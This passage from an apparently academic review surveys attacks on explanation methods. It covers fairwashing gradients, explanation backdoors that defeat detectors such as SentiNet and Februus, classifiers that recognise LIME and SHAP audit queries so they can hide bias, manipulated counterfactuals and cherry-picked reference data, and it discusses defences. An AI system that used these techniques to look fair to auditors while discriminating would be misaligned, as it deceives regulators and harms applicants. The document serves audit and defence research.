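| −0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2 |
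| −1 | x₂ | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |

With k = −1, all the importance moves to the other feature. No test on real records can distinguish these models, because they differ only on inputs that never occur.

The explanation for k = −1 is not strictly false, since f′ then uses x₂ and ignores x₁. But suppose x₁ records an applicant's sex and x₂ is another entry that always matches it. The new model treats every real applicant exactly as the old one did, while its explanation no longer mentions sex.

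Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, apply the same trick to a loan model. The model uses gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, with a weight of 0.9, and income with a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds the tax each applicant pays, which in this example is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times that amount to the score without changing it. For a man whose income is 1 on the model's scale, the sums are:

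| Feature | Value | Original weight | Original contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −400 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

Both models give a woman with the same income a total of −0.8. Converted to probabilities, these totals give the man a 73% chance of a loan and the woman a 31% chance. But an explanation based on the new contributions makes gender look trivial compared with income and tax.

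Anders and colleagues call this example oversimplified. An auditor who noticed that the two huge contributions almost cancel would detect the forgery. The auditor could also ignore the explanation and compare the decisions for men and women with equal incomes. This would reveal the discrimination, because the forgery does not change the decisions.

The theorem behind the example is much more general. Suppose each record consists of D numbers, but real records vary in only d independent directions around any point. A photograph might have 10,000 pixels, for instance, while realistic changes to it follow only 100 directions. Anders and colleagues prove that for any smooth model and any target explanation, a second model exists that gives identical outputs on all real data and whose gradient satisfies

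average squared difference from the target ≤ d/D.

The bound assumes that both explanations are scaled so that no entry is larger than 0.5 in size. Real data fix the model's slope in d directions, since moving in those directions leads to other real records with known outputs. The attacker is free to set the slopes in the remaining D − d directions and makes them match the target exactly. With the scaling, each fixed direction adds at most 1 to the sum of squared differences, and dividing the sum by D gives the bound, which is 0.01 for the imaginary photographs.

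The attacker therefore controls the explanation almost entirely. In the two-input example, the entries of the gradient must still add up to 1, because their sum is the slope along the line of real records. The proof covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It shows that a suitable model exists, but not that an attacker can find it by training a network of a given size.

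Anders and colleagues therefore tried the attack on three collections of small images, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They penalised any change in the outputs, which is stricter than requiring good accuracy, as Heo and colleagues did. The retrained networks produced heatmaps in the shape of the number 42, and their accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained network fooled three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients.

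### Keeping only the directions in which real data vary

The theorem also suggests a defence. If the attacker controls only the directions in which real data do not vary, the defender can remove those directions from the explanation. Anders and colleagues do this by projecting the gradient onto the remaining directions. In the two-input example, real records vary only along the direction (1, 1), and the projection of (1 + k, −k) onto it is (0.5, 0.5) for every k. For the loan model, the projected weights are about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, both before and after the manipulation, so the explanation again ranks gender first.

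The defence requires knowing how real data vary around the case being explained. Anders and colleagues estimate this by fitting a flat surface through the case's nearest neighbours in the training data. This worked for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but the CIFAR-10 images were too far apart, so the researchers trained a separate network to learn the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging. When they attacked the projected explanations directly, they found them considerably harder to forge than the ordinary ones, though the defence depends on how accurate the estimate is.

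The projection also discards information. The answer (0.5, 0.5) credits two inputs equally even if the model uses only one, and the loan model's tax entry gets some credit although the original model ignored tax. An auditor cannot tell from a projected explanation whether a bank uses sex itself or an entry that always matches it. A refused applicant cannot compute a projected explanation without the bank's model and a good sample of its data.

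### False explanations that appear on a signal

The networks described so far always give false explanations, so a suspicious user may eventually notice a pattern. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. According to Baniecki and Biecek, attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. Companies that outsource training or download finished networks are vulnerable because they test what they receive on inputs without the trigger.

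Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, built an early explanation backdoor, aimed at GradCAM. Their altered network gave normal heatmaps for ordinary photographs. If a photograph contained small smiley stickers, the heatmap highlighted the stickers, which had nothing to do with the classification. The altered and original networks both had an accuracy of 71.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 69.0% on photographs with stickers. The attack required changes to the network's structure as well as its weights, and a careful buyer might spot these changes.

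Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger kept the network's structure and changed only its weights. They revised their 2022 paper and published it in 2023 as *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*. Their experiments covered three explanation methods and used ResNet20, a small network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The backdoors hardly affected its accuracy on images without a trigger.

The simplest backdoor is meant to falsify the explanation without changing the prediction. The trigger was a small square added to the image, which made the heatmap show a square whatever else the image contained. However, accuracy on images with the trigger fell by about 3 points for two of the explanation methods and by as much as 10 for plain gradients.

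A red-herring backdoor changes the prediction and supplies a distracting explanation. Noppel and colleagues made the network classify over 99% of the images marked with the trigger as cars, with heatmaps that showed either a fixed meaningless pattern or the reverse of the true explanation. The attack is better suited to malware detection, where analysts expect to see reasons. Noppel and colleagues also tested it on a detector for malicious Android apps, in which an analyst would see the ten features that mattered most. The detector classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, and the ten features were almost always typical of harmless apps.

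The third backdoor, full disguise, changes the prediction but keeps the explanation that the unmarked image would have had. This defeats defences that count on the heatmap to highlight the trigger, as it usually does with an ordinary backdoor. SentiNet, a detection system, cuts out the highlighted region and tests whether it also misleads the network when pasted onto other images. Februus, a related system, paints over the region before the network classifies the image. Noppel tested both:

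| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and the region SentiNet cuts out (1 is complete) | 0.71 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Accuracy in telling marked from unmarked images with SentiNet's measurements (guessing gives 50%) | 99–100% | 56–65% |
| Share of marked images still misclassified after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

The overlap figures are for SentiNet's usual threshold and the accuracy figures cover several thresholds.

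### Which defences exist

Noppel tried several simple countermeasures. Adding noise to the input ruined the network's accuracy on ordinary images well before it disabled the trigger. Checking with a second explanation method often helped, because a backdoor designed for one method usually didn't work against another. But a backdoor trained against three methods at once worked against all three, although the network's accuracy on marked images fell to about 80% when the attack was meant to leave the prediction unchanged.

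SmoothGrad slightly weakened a backdoor designed for plain gradients, but a backdoor designed for SmoothGrad was fully effective. Heo and colleagues had found SmoothGrad hard to fool, but they trained their network to falsify plain gradients and only then looked at the smoothed heatmaps. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well SmoothGrad resists an attacker who targets it from the start.

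When Noppel defended the thesis in April 2026, only one published method was designed to remove such manipulations from a finished network. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag proposed it in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024). It replaces the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages stored during training, with layers that normalise each channel's features. The owner of a downloaded network can do this without knowing the trigger, but Noppel considers it an open question whether the method works against an attacker who expects it.

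Defences against ordinary backdoors may partly work against backdoors that change only the explanation. One such defence, fine-pruning, alternates between removing units from the network and retraining it on data known to be clean. It assumes that the trigger strongly activates particular units, and nobody knows whether this holds when the backdoor changes only the explanation. Fang and Choromanska tested fine-pruning and three other established defences on backdoors of this kind, and Noppel notes that not all of the defences worked.

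Full disguise still changes the prediction, so methods that look for triggers without using an explanation could still detect it. Noppel expects input-cleaning methods of this kind to work, but knew of none developed or tested against this attack. Making explanations more stable could help the attacker, who wants the explanation to stay the same when the prediction changes. The defender needs an explanation that changes noticeably whenever the predicted class does.

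Defences are weakest against networks that predict normally but produce false explanations, as in Heo and colleagues' attack. Noppel knew of no thorough research on detecting such networks, nor of any work on cleaning training data specifically to prevent explanation attacks. Projection should in principle work against them, because it depends on the data and not on the weights the attacker changed. However, Anders and colleagues demonstrated it only on small images and a toy loan model.

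## A biased classifier that looks fair to LIME and SHAP

A company that can recognise the invented records LIME and SHAP send to its model can answer them with one rule and judge real people by another. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built the first such system in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Their attacker wants to use a discriminatory model for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Regulators and customers can submit records and read the outputs, but cannot inspect the model. The attacker can leave this model unchanged, whereas the attacks on image networks require retraining.

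### Two rules and a detector

The system consists of a biased rule b, a harmless rule h and a detector that sorts incoming records into real and invented ones. Its answer e(x) to a record x is:

- e(x) = b(x) if the detector classifies x as real
- e(x) = h(x) if the detector classifies x as invented

Building the detector is an ordinary classification task. The company labels its own records as real, alters each of them in the way LIME or SHAP would, and labels the altered copies as invented. Slack and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on the two groups. When they compressed one dataset to two dimensions and plotted it, LIME's copies lay well away from most of the real records, which suggested that a detector could easily tell them apart.

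Suppose a bank's biased rule is to lend to men and refuse women, and its harmless rule is to lend to anyone whose repayments would be low compared with their income. A 22-year-old woman applies for a loan. She has been in her job for three years, and her repayments would be high compared with her income. The bank refuses her because she is a woman. LIME then generates thousands of altered copies of her record, and the table shows four of them.

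| Record | Sex | Repayments | Age | Years in job | Detector | Biased rule alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Woman | High | 22 | 3 | Real | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy 1 | Woman | Low | 24 | 30 | Invented | Refuse | Lend |
| Copy 2 | Woman | High | 19 | 12 | Invented | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy 3 | Man | Low | 22 | 25 | Invented | Lend | Lend |
| Copy 4 | Man | High | 21 | 17 | Invented | Lend | Refuse |

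LIME fits a linear model to the answers, counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0. For the biased rule alone, being a man gets a coefficient of 1 and low repayments get 0. For the whole system the coefficients swap, so LIME attributes the refusal to high repayments, a believable reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Slack and colleagues report the same pattern in a real case, where the attack moved the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for an irrelevant feature from 0 to 0.42.

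An auditor can expose the discrimination by submitting matched pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The applicant's male counterpart, aged 22 with three years in his job, could easily exist, so the detector should classify him as real, and the bank will offer him the loan. The same test would expose the discrimination in Anders and colleagues' loan model.

### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who is at high risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict whether violent crime is above the median. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rules used only race for the first two datasets and only sex for German Credit.

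The harmless rules used decoys, features that LIME and SHAP were meant to identify as the reason for a decision. For German Credit, the decoy was the size of the loan instalments relative to income. For the other datasets, the researchers added one or two random features unrelated to race. With two decoys, the harmless rule gave a positive answer when exactly one of them was on.

| Dataset | LIME: decoy ranked first | SHAP, one decoy: sensitive feature still first | SHAP, two decoys: sensitive feature still first | SHAP version: decisions that match the biased rule |
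|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 16% | 33% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 0% | 29% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 15% | Not tested | 80% |

The LIME figures are for one decoy. When there were two, they ranked first and second in nearly every explanation. The systems built to deceive LIME also made the same decisions as the biased rule on every real case in the test.

The last column shows that deceiving SHAP made the classifier depart from its biased rule on some real cases. In Communities and Crime, a quarter of the real cases got a different answer from the one the biased rule would have given, because the detector misclassified them as invented records. The detector must have misclassified more than a quarter of the real cases, since the two rules sometimes agree by chance. A company that hides its discrimination from SHAP this way therefore discriminates somewhat less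 than it intended.

### Why SHAP was harder to deceive

The attack's success depends on how accurate its detector is. Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and rated them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses invented records or raises false alarms. The attack on LIME needed a score of about 0.8, above which LIME was very vulnerable. SHAP's explanations began to change at around 0.45, but the change was gradual, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

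SHAP's invented records are harder to recognise than LIME's because they combine values from real records. Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the attack on the same three datasets in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022). Their detectors were 99% accurate on LIME's queries but only 71% to 85% accurate on SHAP's. These figures average the accuracy on real and invented records. Some of SHAP's invented records differ from the applicant's in only one or two entries, so they are probably often impossible to tell from real ones.

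SHAP's attributions must also add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, which is why two decoys worked less well than one. Suppose the average output is 0.5 and the output for this case is 1. A single decoy that decides the answer gets the whole difference of 0.5. With two decoys, each gets 0.25, because knowing one doesn't help predict the answer without knowing the other. If SHAP still attributes some importance to race, that importance then only has to exceed 0.25 for race to rank first.

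Changing the settings of either method did little to help the auditor. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the researchers changed how LIME weighted the copies, and the attack on SHAP still worked with 5 or 15 reference records instead of 10. However, a system designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so an auditor benefits from using both. The company could presumably respond by training its detector on both kinds of query.

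### Equal advice for the auditor, cheaper advice for one group

An auditor can also use counterfactual explanations to check for discrimination. If women have to change much more than men to get a loan, the model is treating them unfairly, even if sex never appears in its explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks that pass this check but still let one group get a favourable decision with much smaller changes.

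The attack exploits the way common programs look for a counterfactual. They start from the applicant's record x and adjust it in small steps to reduce the sum

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the predicted probability of a good outcome for the adjusted record x′, d is the distance from the original record, and λ sets the balance between them. The search stops when no small step reduces the sum further, so the result depends on where the search started, and it may miss a much closer counterfactual. The company trains the network so that a search from a man's true record ends far away, while a search from a slightly altered record ends nearby. In one illustration, the alteration changes a man's age by half a year. The auditor searches from the true records and finds similar distances for men and women. The company quietly alters the men's records before searching, which gives men advice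 that is easier to follow.

Training such a network takes two stages:

1. Find a small alteration δ, the same for everyone in the favoured group, together with an accurate network that gives refused members of that group a good outcome once δ is added.
2. Keep δ fixed and adjust the network until the average costs are equal for both groups on true records, but low for the favoured group when the search starts from altered ones.

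For the second stage, the company must know how each counterfactual moves when the network's weights change. Slack and colleagues calculate this using the fact that the sum the search program minimises has zero slope wherever a search stops. The company therefore needs to know that sum, but not the steps the program takes to minimise it.

They attacked four methods: the original by Wachter and colleagues; a sparse version that favours changing few features; DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals; and one that steers towards prototypes, which are typical successful cases. The table gives the average costs in Communities and Crime, where the protected group is majority-black communities. An unmodified network was 81.2% accurate.

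| Search method | Cost, protected group | Cost, other group | Other group after adding δ | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Sparse version | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times | 81.1% |

The disguise worked well for three of the four methods. For DiCE, the protected group's costs were still about 16% higher, which an auditor might notice. The reported reductions for German Credit were smaller, between 1.8 and 2.2 times, and the published costs for two of the methods do not match the gaps and reductions printed beside them. The alteration was not always slight. For two methods on German Credit, it totalled more than two standard deviations across only seven features.

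The simple defence of starting the search from a randomly disturbed copy of the record worked best, cutting the reduction for Wachter and colleagues' method from 20.1 to 1.2 times. The network's accuracy also fell, to 75.3%, which suggests that Slack and colleagues trained a new network against this version of the search. If so, the defence worked even against an attacker who knew about it. Starting from a completely random record left a reduction of 4.3 times. The attack also weakened when the search could change fewer features, and when the network had a quarter as many parameters, although the smaller network's accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

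The company also has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because public agencies often publish their tests, but they left open whether an attack on one method would work on another. A method guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual would remove the weakness, since its answer would not depend on where the search starts.

### Making the queries look like real people

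The attack on LIME and SHAP fails if the detector cannot recognise the queries, so many proposed defences make the queries more realistic. Baniecki and Biecek describe one that uses data generators to produce the altered records, which made both LIME and SHAP more robust. Another, Neighbourhood SHAP, takes its reference values from people similar to the applicant. It reduced the attack's effect, but Carmichael and Scheirer note that nobody has established how good its explanations are compared with those of ordinary SHAP. A constrained version of LIME also helped, though an expert has to write its constraints by hand.

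*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes two ways to keep SHAP close to real data. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features. The other trains a model to estimate the output directly from the remaining features, which is more stable but less flexible. The paper also warns that ordinary off-manifold queries can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes.

An attacker who knows how the auditor generates records can train a new detector on records generated the same way, so the defence works against that attacker only if the new detector also does badly. Slack and colleagues' results suggest that LIME should be protected if the new detector's F1 score is below 0.8, but SHAP's explanations may be distorted a little even at 0.5.

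Knockoffs are meant to prevent the classifier from detecting SHAP's artificial records. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a record, constructed so that swapping any of its entries into the original produces a plausible record. The applicant aged 22 with three years in her job might get a knockoff aged 25 with five years. Swapping one entry gives either 22 with five years or 25 with three years, both of which are believable, so SHAP can use the knockoff to fill in whichever features it leaves out. Baniecki and Biecek report that this defends effectively against Slack and colleagues' attack.

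With perfect knockoffs, the mixed records follow the same distribution as real ones, so no detector that looks at one record at a time can do better than guessing. Perfect knockoffs are hard to make, however. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) cautions that knockoffs match the original distribution only under conditions that most realistic cases do not meet. An attacker could train a detector to spot the remaining differences.

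The company could also detect an audit from the pattern of queries. An audit may send hundreds of variations on one applicant within minutes, and a bank can notice that even if each record is believable. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore advise auditors to spread out their queries.

Realistic queries do not protect against every attack on SHAP either. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that rearrange a model's outputs without changing the averages used to calculate Shapley values. These attacks need no detector. The paper proves that Shapley values are vulnerable to them, but SHAP only estimates those values and could detect the attacks in some experiments. A company that produces the explanations itself can also choose misleading reference data, as in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022).

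### Discarding suspicious answers

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the queries as they are and examine the answers. Their auditor first collects real records and the system's answers to them. For each invented record, the auditor then finds the 15 nearest real ones and checks whether they got the same answer. The score is

s = D_other / (D_other + D_same)

where D_same is the distance to the farthest neighbour with the same answer and D_other the distance to the farthest neighbour with a different one. A low score means that the answer is out of place. Take copy 4 in the table, the man with high repayments whom the system refused. Most of the real people near him are men with loans. If the farthest of them is at a distance of 2 and the farthest refused neighbour is at a distance of 6, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. Had the system offered him a loan, it would have been 6/8, or 0.75.

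The auditor can use the scores in two ways. One is to compare the scores of real and invented records, because a large gap suggests that the system treats them differently. In the experiments, this comparison identified every attack without a false alarm. For SHAP the separation was clear, with gaps of at most 0 for honest systems and at least 0.12 for dishonest ones. For LIME, honest systems had gaps of up to 0.11 and dishonest ones started at 0.12. That margin is no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs, so a regulator who had to set the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong.

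The other use is to discard the low-scoring records, generate new ones and compute the explanation from the records that are kept. Carmichael and Scheirer scored each explanation on how well it ranked the features the system used to classify real people. On COMPAS, LIME scored 0.31 without an attack, 0.10 under an attack with two decoys, and 0.31 again when the defence was added. On German Credit, the defence raised SHAP's score from 0.12 to 0.27. The defence only partly worked on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where it moved race up to second place in LIME's explanations but not to first.

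Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a company that only sometimes gives false answers, and they cite evidence that occasional manipulation is hard to detect. A company could also choose a harmless rule that rarely contradicts the biased one on inputs similar to real people's data. The false answers would then be harder to notice, but LIME and SHAP would also pick up more of the biased rule.

### Explaining from past decisions alone

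Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid invented records entirely. Their method looks only at decisions the system has already made about real cases, and asks how well each feature predicts them. It fits a single formula to the whole dataset:

C(x) ≈ F(G + the sum of f_j(x_j) over the known features j)

C(x) is the system's decision, G is the starting value when nothing is known about the person, and F turns the total into a probability. The method hides a new random selection of features at each step of training, so the formula learns to predict as accurately as possible from the rest. The importance of an applicant's income is the amount f_j(x_j) that it adds to the total.

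Rawal and colleagues rebuilt Slack and colleagues' attack on the same datasets. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Dataset and decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same system | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
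| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| German Credit, one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When Rule of Thumb failed, it never ranked a decoy first, but chose another feature of the community, perhaps one closely related to race. The attack's results also varied between the two studies. Race still came first in 1% of SHAP's explanations for Communities and Crime with two decoys, compared with 29% in the original experiment.

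The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the attacker designed these systems to deceive LIME and SHAP, not Rule of Thumb. The biased rules also used a single feature, which is the easiest case to detect. But there is good reason to expect the result to hold against an attacker who adapts, because Rule of Thumb's explanation depends only on real records and the decisions made about them. Changing the answers to invented records has no effect on it. To alter the explanation, the company would have to change how it treats real people or tamper with the records it hands over.

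A drawback of Rule of Thumb is that it measures what predicts a decision, which may not be what the system used. If a bank decides by postcode and postcodes correlate with race, the method may attribute part of the decision to race. Like Anders and colleagues' projected explanations, Rule of Thumb cannot separate two entries that always match. Its formula also adds up separate effects, so it cannot properly represent a rule in which sex matters only in combination with something else. Rawal and colleagues see the method as useful to regulators, who under the European Union's AI Act can get a company's datasets but normally cannot submit new records to its system.

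### Can an explanation prove that a model is fair?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that better defences will never fully solve the problem. They claim that for any post-hoc method that can only submit inputs and read outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that get the same explanations. They conclude that these methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Procedural fairness here means that people alike in every relevant respect are judged in the same way, whatever group they belong to.

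The proof sketch adapts earlier constructions, including that of Anders and colleagues, and works much like Slack and colleagues' attack. It starts with an unfair model and builds a second one that makes the same decisions about real people but gives a fair model's answers to every query the auditor makes. The auditor therefore receives the fair model's explanations.

This works only if the auditor's queries differ from real cases. A model cannot give two answers to the same record unless something else, such as the timing, reveals that an auditor sent it. The argument therefore does not cover an auditor who queries realistic matched pairs, uses perfect knockoffs or works from past decisions. The definitions are also a problem. Popoola and Sheppard define a model as unfair when its explanations differ between groups, so two models that get the same explanation for every person are either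 both fair or both unfair. The sketch does show that a model's decisions can be unfair while its explanations look fair, as Slack and colleagues had already demonstrated.

Popoola and Sheppard also make a causal argument. To know whether sex affected a decision, one would have to see the same person judged as a man and as a woman, but each person appears in the data only once. This is a serious objection to methods that rely on past decisions, but it has less force against an auditor who can query the system and change only the entry for sex. That test still misses discrimination through other entries. If the bank ignores sex but penalises career breaks, which more women than men have taken, both versions of each application will get the same answer. Whether the bank is being unfair to women depends on why people take career breaks and whether the breaks have any bearing on repayment, neither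 of which can be learned from an explanation of the model.

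## Choosing the method, the data or the model to get a wanted explanation

Even if its model is not deceptive, a bank can mislead someone by computing several standard explanations of the same decision and handing over the one it likes best. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, 2023) distinguishes this choice from attacks on the model or its data. The choice leaves little evidence for an investigator, because the bank produced every explanation with ordinary software used in the ordinary way.

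### Four explanations of one prediction

Bordt and colleagues trained a model to predict from 12 census entries whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year. The model, a gradient boosted tree, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and was right 87% of the time on test data. They explained the model's prediction for one person with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and an attribution based on DiCE's counterfactuals. The four explanations clearly disagreed. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE gave its largest number to capital gains.

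Some disagreement between explanation methods is expected because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that it supports their case, since a bank could get the explanation it wants by choosing what to measure.

The bank still has choices after it settles on a method. LIME's coefficients depend on how many altered copies it makes and how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original. Counterfactuals give the bank even more choice. Bordt and colleagues report more than 100 different ones for each applicant in the German Credit dataset, so a bank could leave out any that mention a feature it would rather not discuss.

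The choice of model can also change the explanation, even when the predictions hardly change. Bordt and colleagues predicted the progression of diabetes with linear regression and with a random forest. The two models were 71% and 74% accurate and made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP explained them differently even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree also worked for logistic regression. On a breast cancer dataset, linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest had none.

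A classifier trained on the breast cancer data with random labels was 36% accurate, while the same kind of classifier trained with the real labels was 96% accurate. Yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another by changing the reference data from one group to both.

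These demonstrations mostly concern individual cases. The published plots cover the first six people in each test set, and for some people two methods give quite similar answers. The demonstrations show that a bank can often choose between different explanations, but not how often it could find the one it wanted.

### Why nobody can point to the correct explanation

An applicant who objects that a bank has picked a convenient explanation would need to show that a different one is correct. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is impossible in principle for a complicated model. The model computes its output from all the features together, and there is no unique mathematical way to divide the result among them. Each explanation method therefore adds its own assumption about what counts as influence.

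Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem applies only once somebody has decided how to represent a missing feature, so it still leaves a choice of explanations. Researchers can rule out bad methods, such as those whose explanations stay the same when the model changes, but many plausible ones remain. Bordt and colleagues compare choosing between them to choosing between two ways of clustering the same data, neither of which is more correct. If the bank's interests are opposed to the applicant's, it can pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to contest.

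The data also limit what any explanation can mention. If a medical dataset records patients' ages but not whether they smoke, an explanation method may attribute a disease to age when smoking caused it, even if everyone involved is honest.

The argument is convincing for feature attributions but weaker for questions about a model that have definite answers. For instance, an auditor with matched pairs can settle whether the bank's model would have approved the same application from a man. So the ambiguity is in how much each feature contributed to a decision, and does not extend to every question about that decision.

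### Would an agreed method remove the choice?

A regulator could take the choice of method away from the bank, for instance by requiring SHAP with fixed settings and a particular software version. The method would not have to be the only correct one, as long as it was the same for everyone and chosen before anyone knew what explanation it would give in a particular case. This would stop a bank from picking whichever of LIME, SHAP and DiCE gave the explanation it wanted, which would solve a good part of the problem.

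Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner who can see all of a bank's source code and training data. The examiner could check that the bank had implemented the explanation method properly, but would find it harder to challenge the choice of model. If the bank has found a model design that works well on its own data, the examiner has little basis for calling the design inappropriate, even though another equally good design would have led to a different explanation.

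The bank also decides how to prepare its data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that everyday choices, such as grouping ages into bands or how to encode race, can change which features SHAP ranks as important, and that a company could use this to hide discrimination. For example, if a bank splits race into several yes/no columns, each column may get a small SHAP value and rank low unless someone adds the values up. A regulator's rules would have to cover data preparation as well as the explanation method.

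Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is sensible for an examiner, but a refused applicant usually cannot query the model and has only the bank's explanation. An agreed explanation method would be an improvement for that applicant, provided the rules also said who chooses the reference data.

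### Moving the reference average

The effect of the reference data is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing a reference person's value with the applicant's changes the score by the weight times the difference between the two values, whatever the other features are. The order of the replacements therefore makes no difference, and averaging over the reference records gives

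SHAP value = weight × (applicant's value − average value in the reference data).

Suppose a bank calculates a risk score, where higher is worse, by adding 10 points for women and 2 points for every £1,000 of debt. If the data record women as 1 and men as 0, the average value for sex is the share of women in the reference data. A female applicant's SHAP value for sex is 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 when 20% of the people in the reference data are women, and 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 when 90% are women.

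If the average reference score changed, the SHAP values would have a different total, which an auditor might notice. The bank can keep the average constant by also choosing reference people with smaller debts. The table is for a woman who owes £10,000 and scores 30.

| | Mostly male reference data | Mostly female reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 20% | 90% |
| Average debts | £5,000 | £1,500 |
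| Average score | 12 | 12 |
| SHAP value for sex | 8 | 1 |
| SHAP value for debts | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Both explanations correctly describe how this applicant differs from the people in the reference data. But an applicant who reads that sex contributed 1 point out of 18 will probably conclude that it hardly mattered, even though the bank adds 10 points to every woman's score. An auditor could prevent this by requiring the bank to compare women only with men. The reference average for sex would then be 0, and sex would get its full 10 points.

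### Editing the records behind a plot

Baniecki and Biecek class both biased samples and altered records as data poisoning. The attacker replaces the dataset X with X′ and leaves the model f unchanged, so that the explanation g(f, X′) differs from g(f, X).

*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) attacked partial dependence plots, which describe a model's general behaviour instead of a single decision. To find the height at 60 in a plot for age, the software sets everybody's age to 60, leaves the other entries unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. It repeats this for every other age.

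Suppose the predicted risk of a heart attack rises by 20 percentage points between the ages of 40 and 60 for patients with high blood pressure, and not at all for other patients. The plot for age rises by 10 points if half the patients in the dataset have high blood pressure, but by only 2 if a tenth do. An attacker can therefore flatten the plot by editing the blood pressure values in the dataset, without changing the ages.

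Baniecki and colleagues automate the search for such edits. One version of their attack works on any model. It makes many copies of the dataset, adds small random changes, swaps columns between copies, keeps the copies whose plots are closest to the wanted plot, and repeats. A faster version uses gradients, so it needs a model that supplies them, such as a neural network.

One experiment made the plot for age slope either upwards or downwards by altering two other variables. Another altered three variables to make the model appear to treat the sexes alike, or to make it look unfair. The changes to the data were small. The average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and never more than 1, was between 0.021 and 0.027.

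The attack assumes that the company can edit the dataset freely and that the auditor has never seen the original. Baniecki and colleagues did not study how easily an auditor could detect the edits. Anyone with even a sample of the original records could look for edits by comparing it with the company's dataset.

The choice of model also affected how far the attack could move the plots. With the heart data, the largest change to the plot for a boosted tree model rose from 1 to 321, on the paper's scale, as the number of trees grew from 10 to 320. For random forests, it fell from 62 to 13. The attack hardly worked on a linear model, where changing the other features can shift the plot up or down but cannot bend it.

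### Choosing real records that pass the tests

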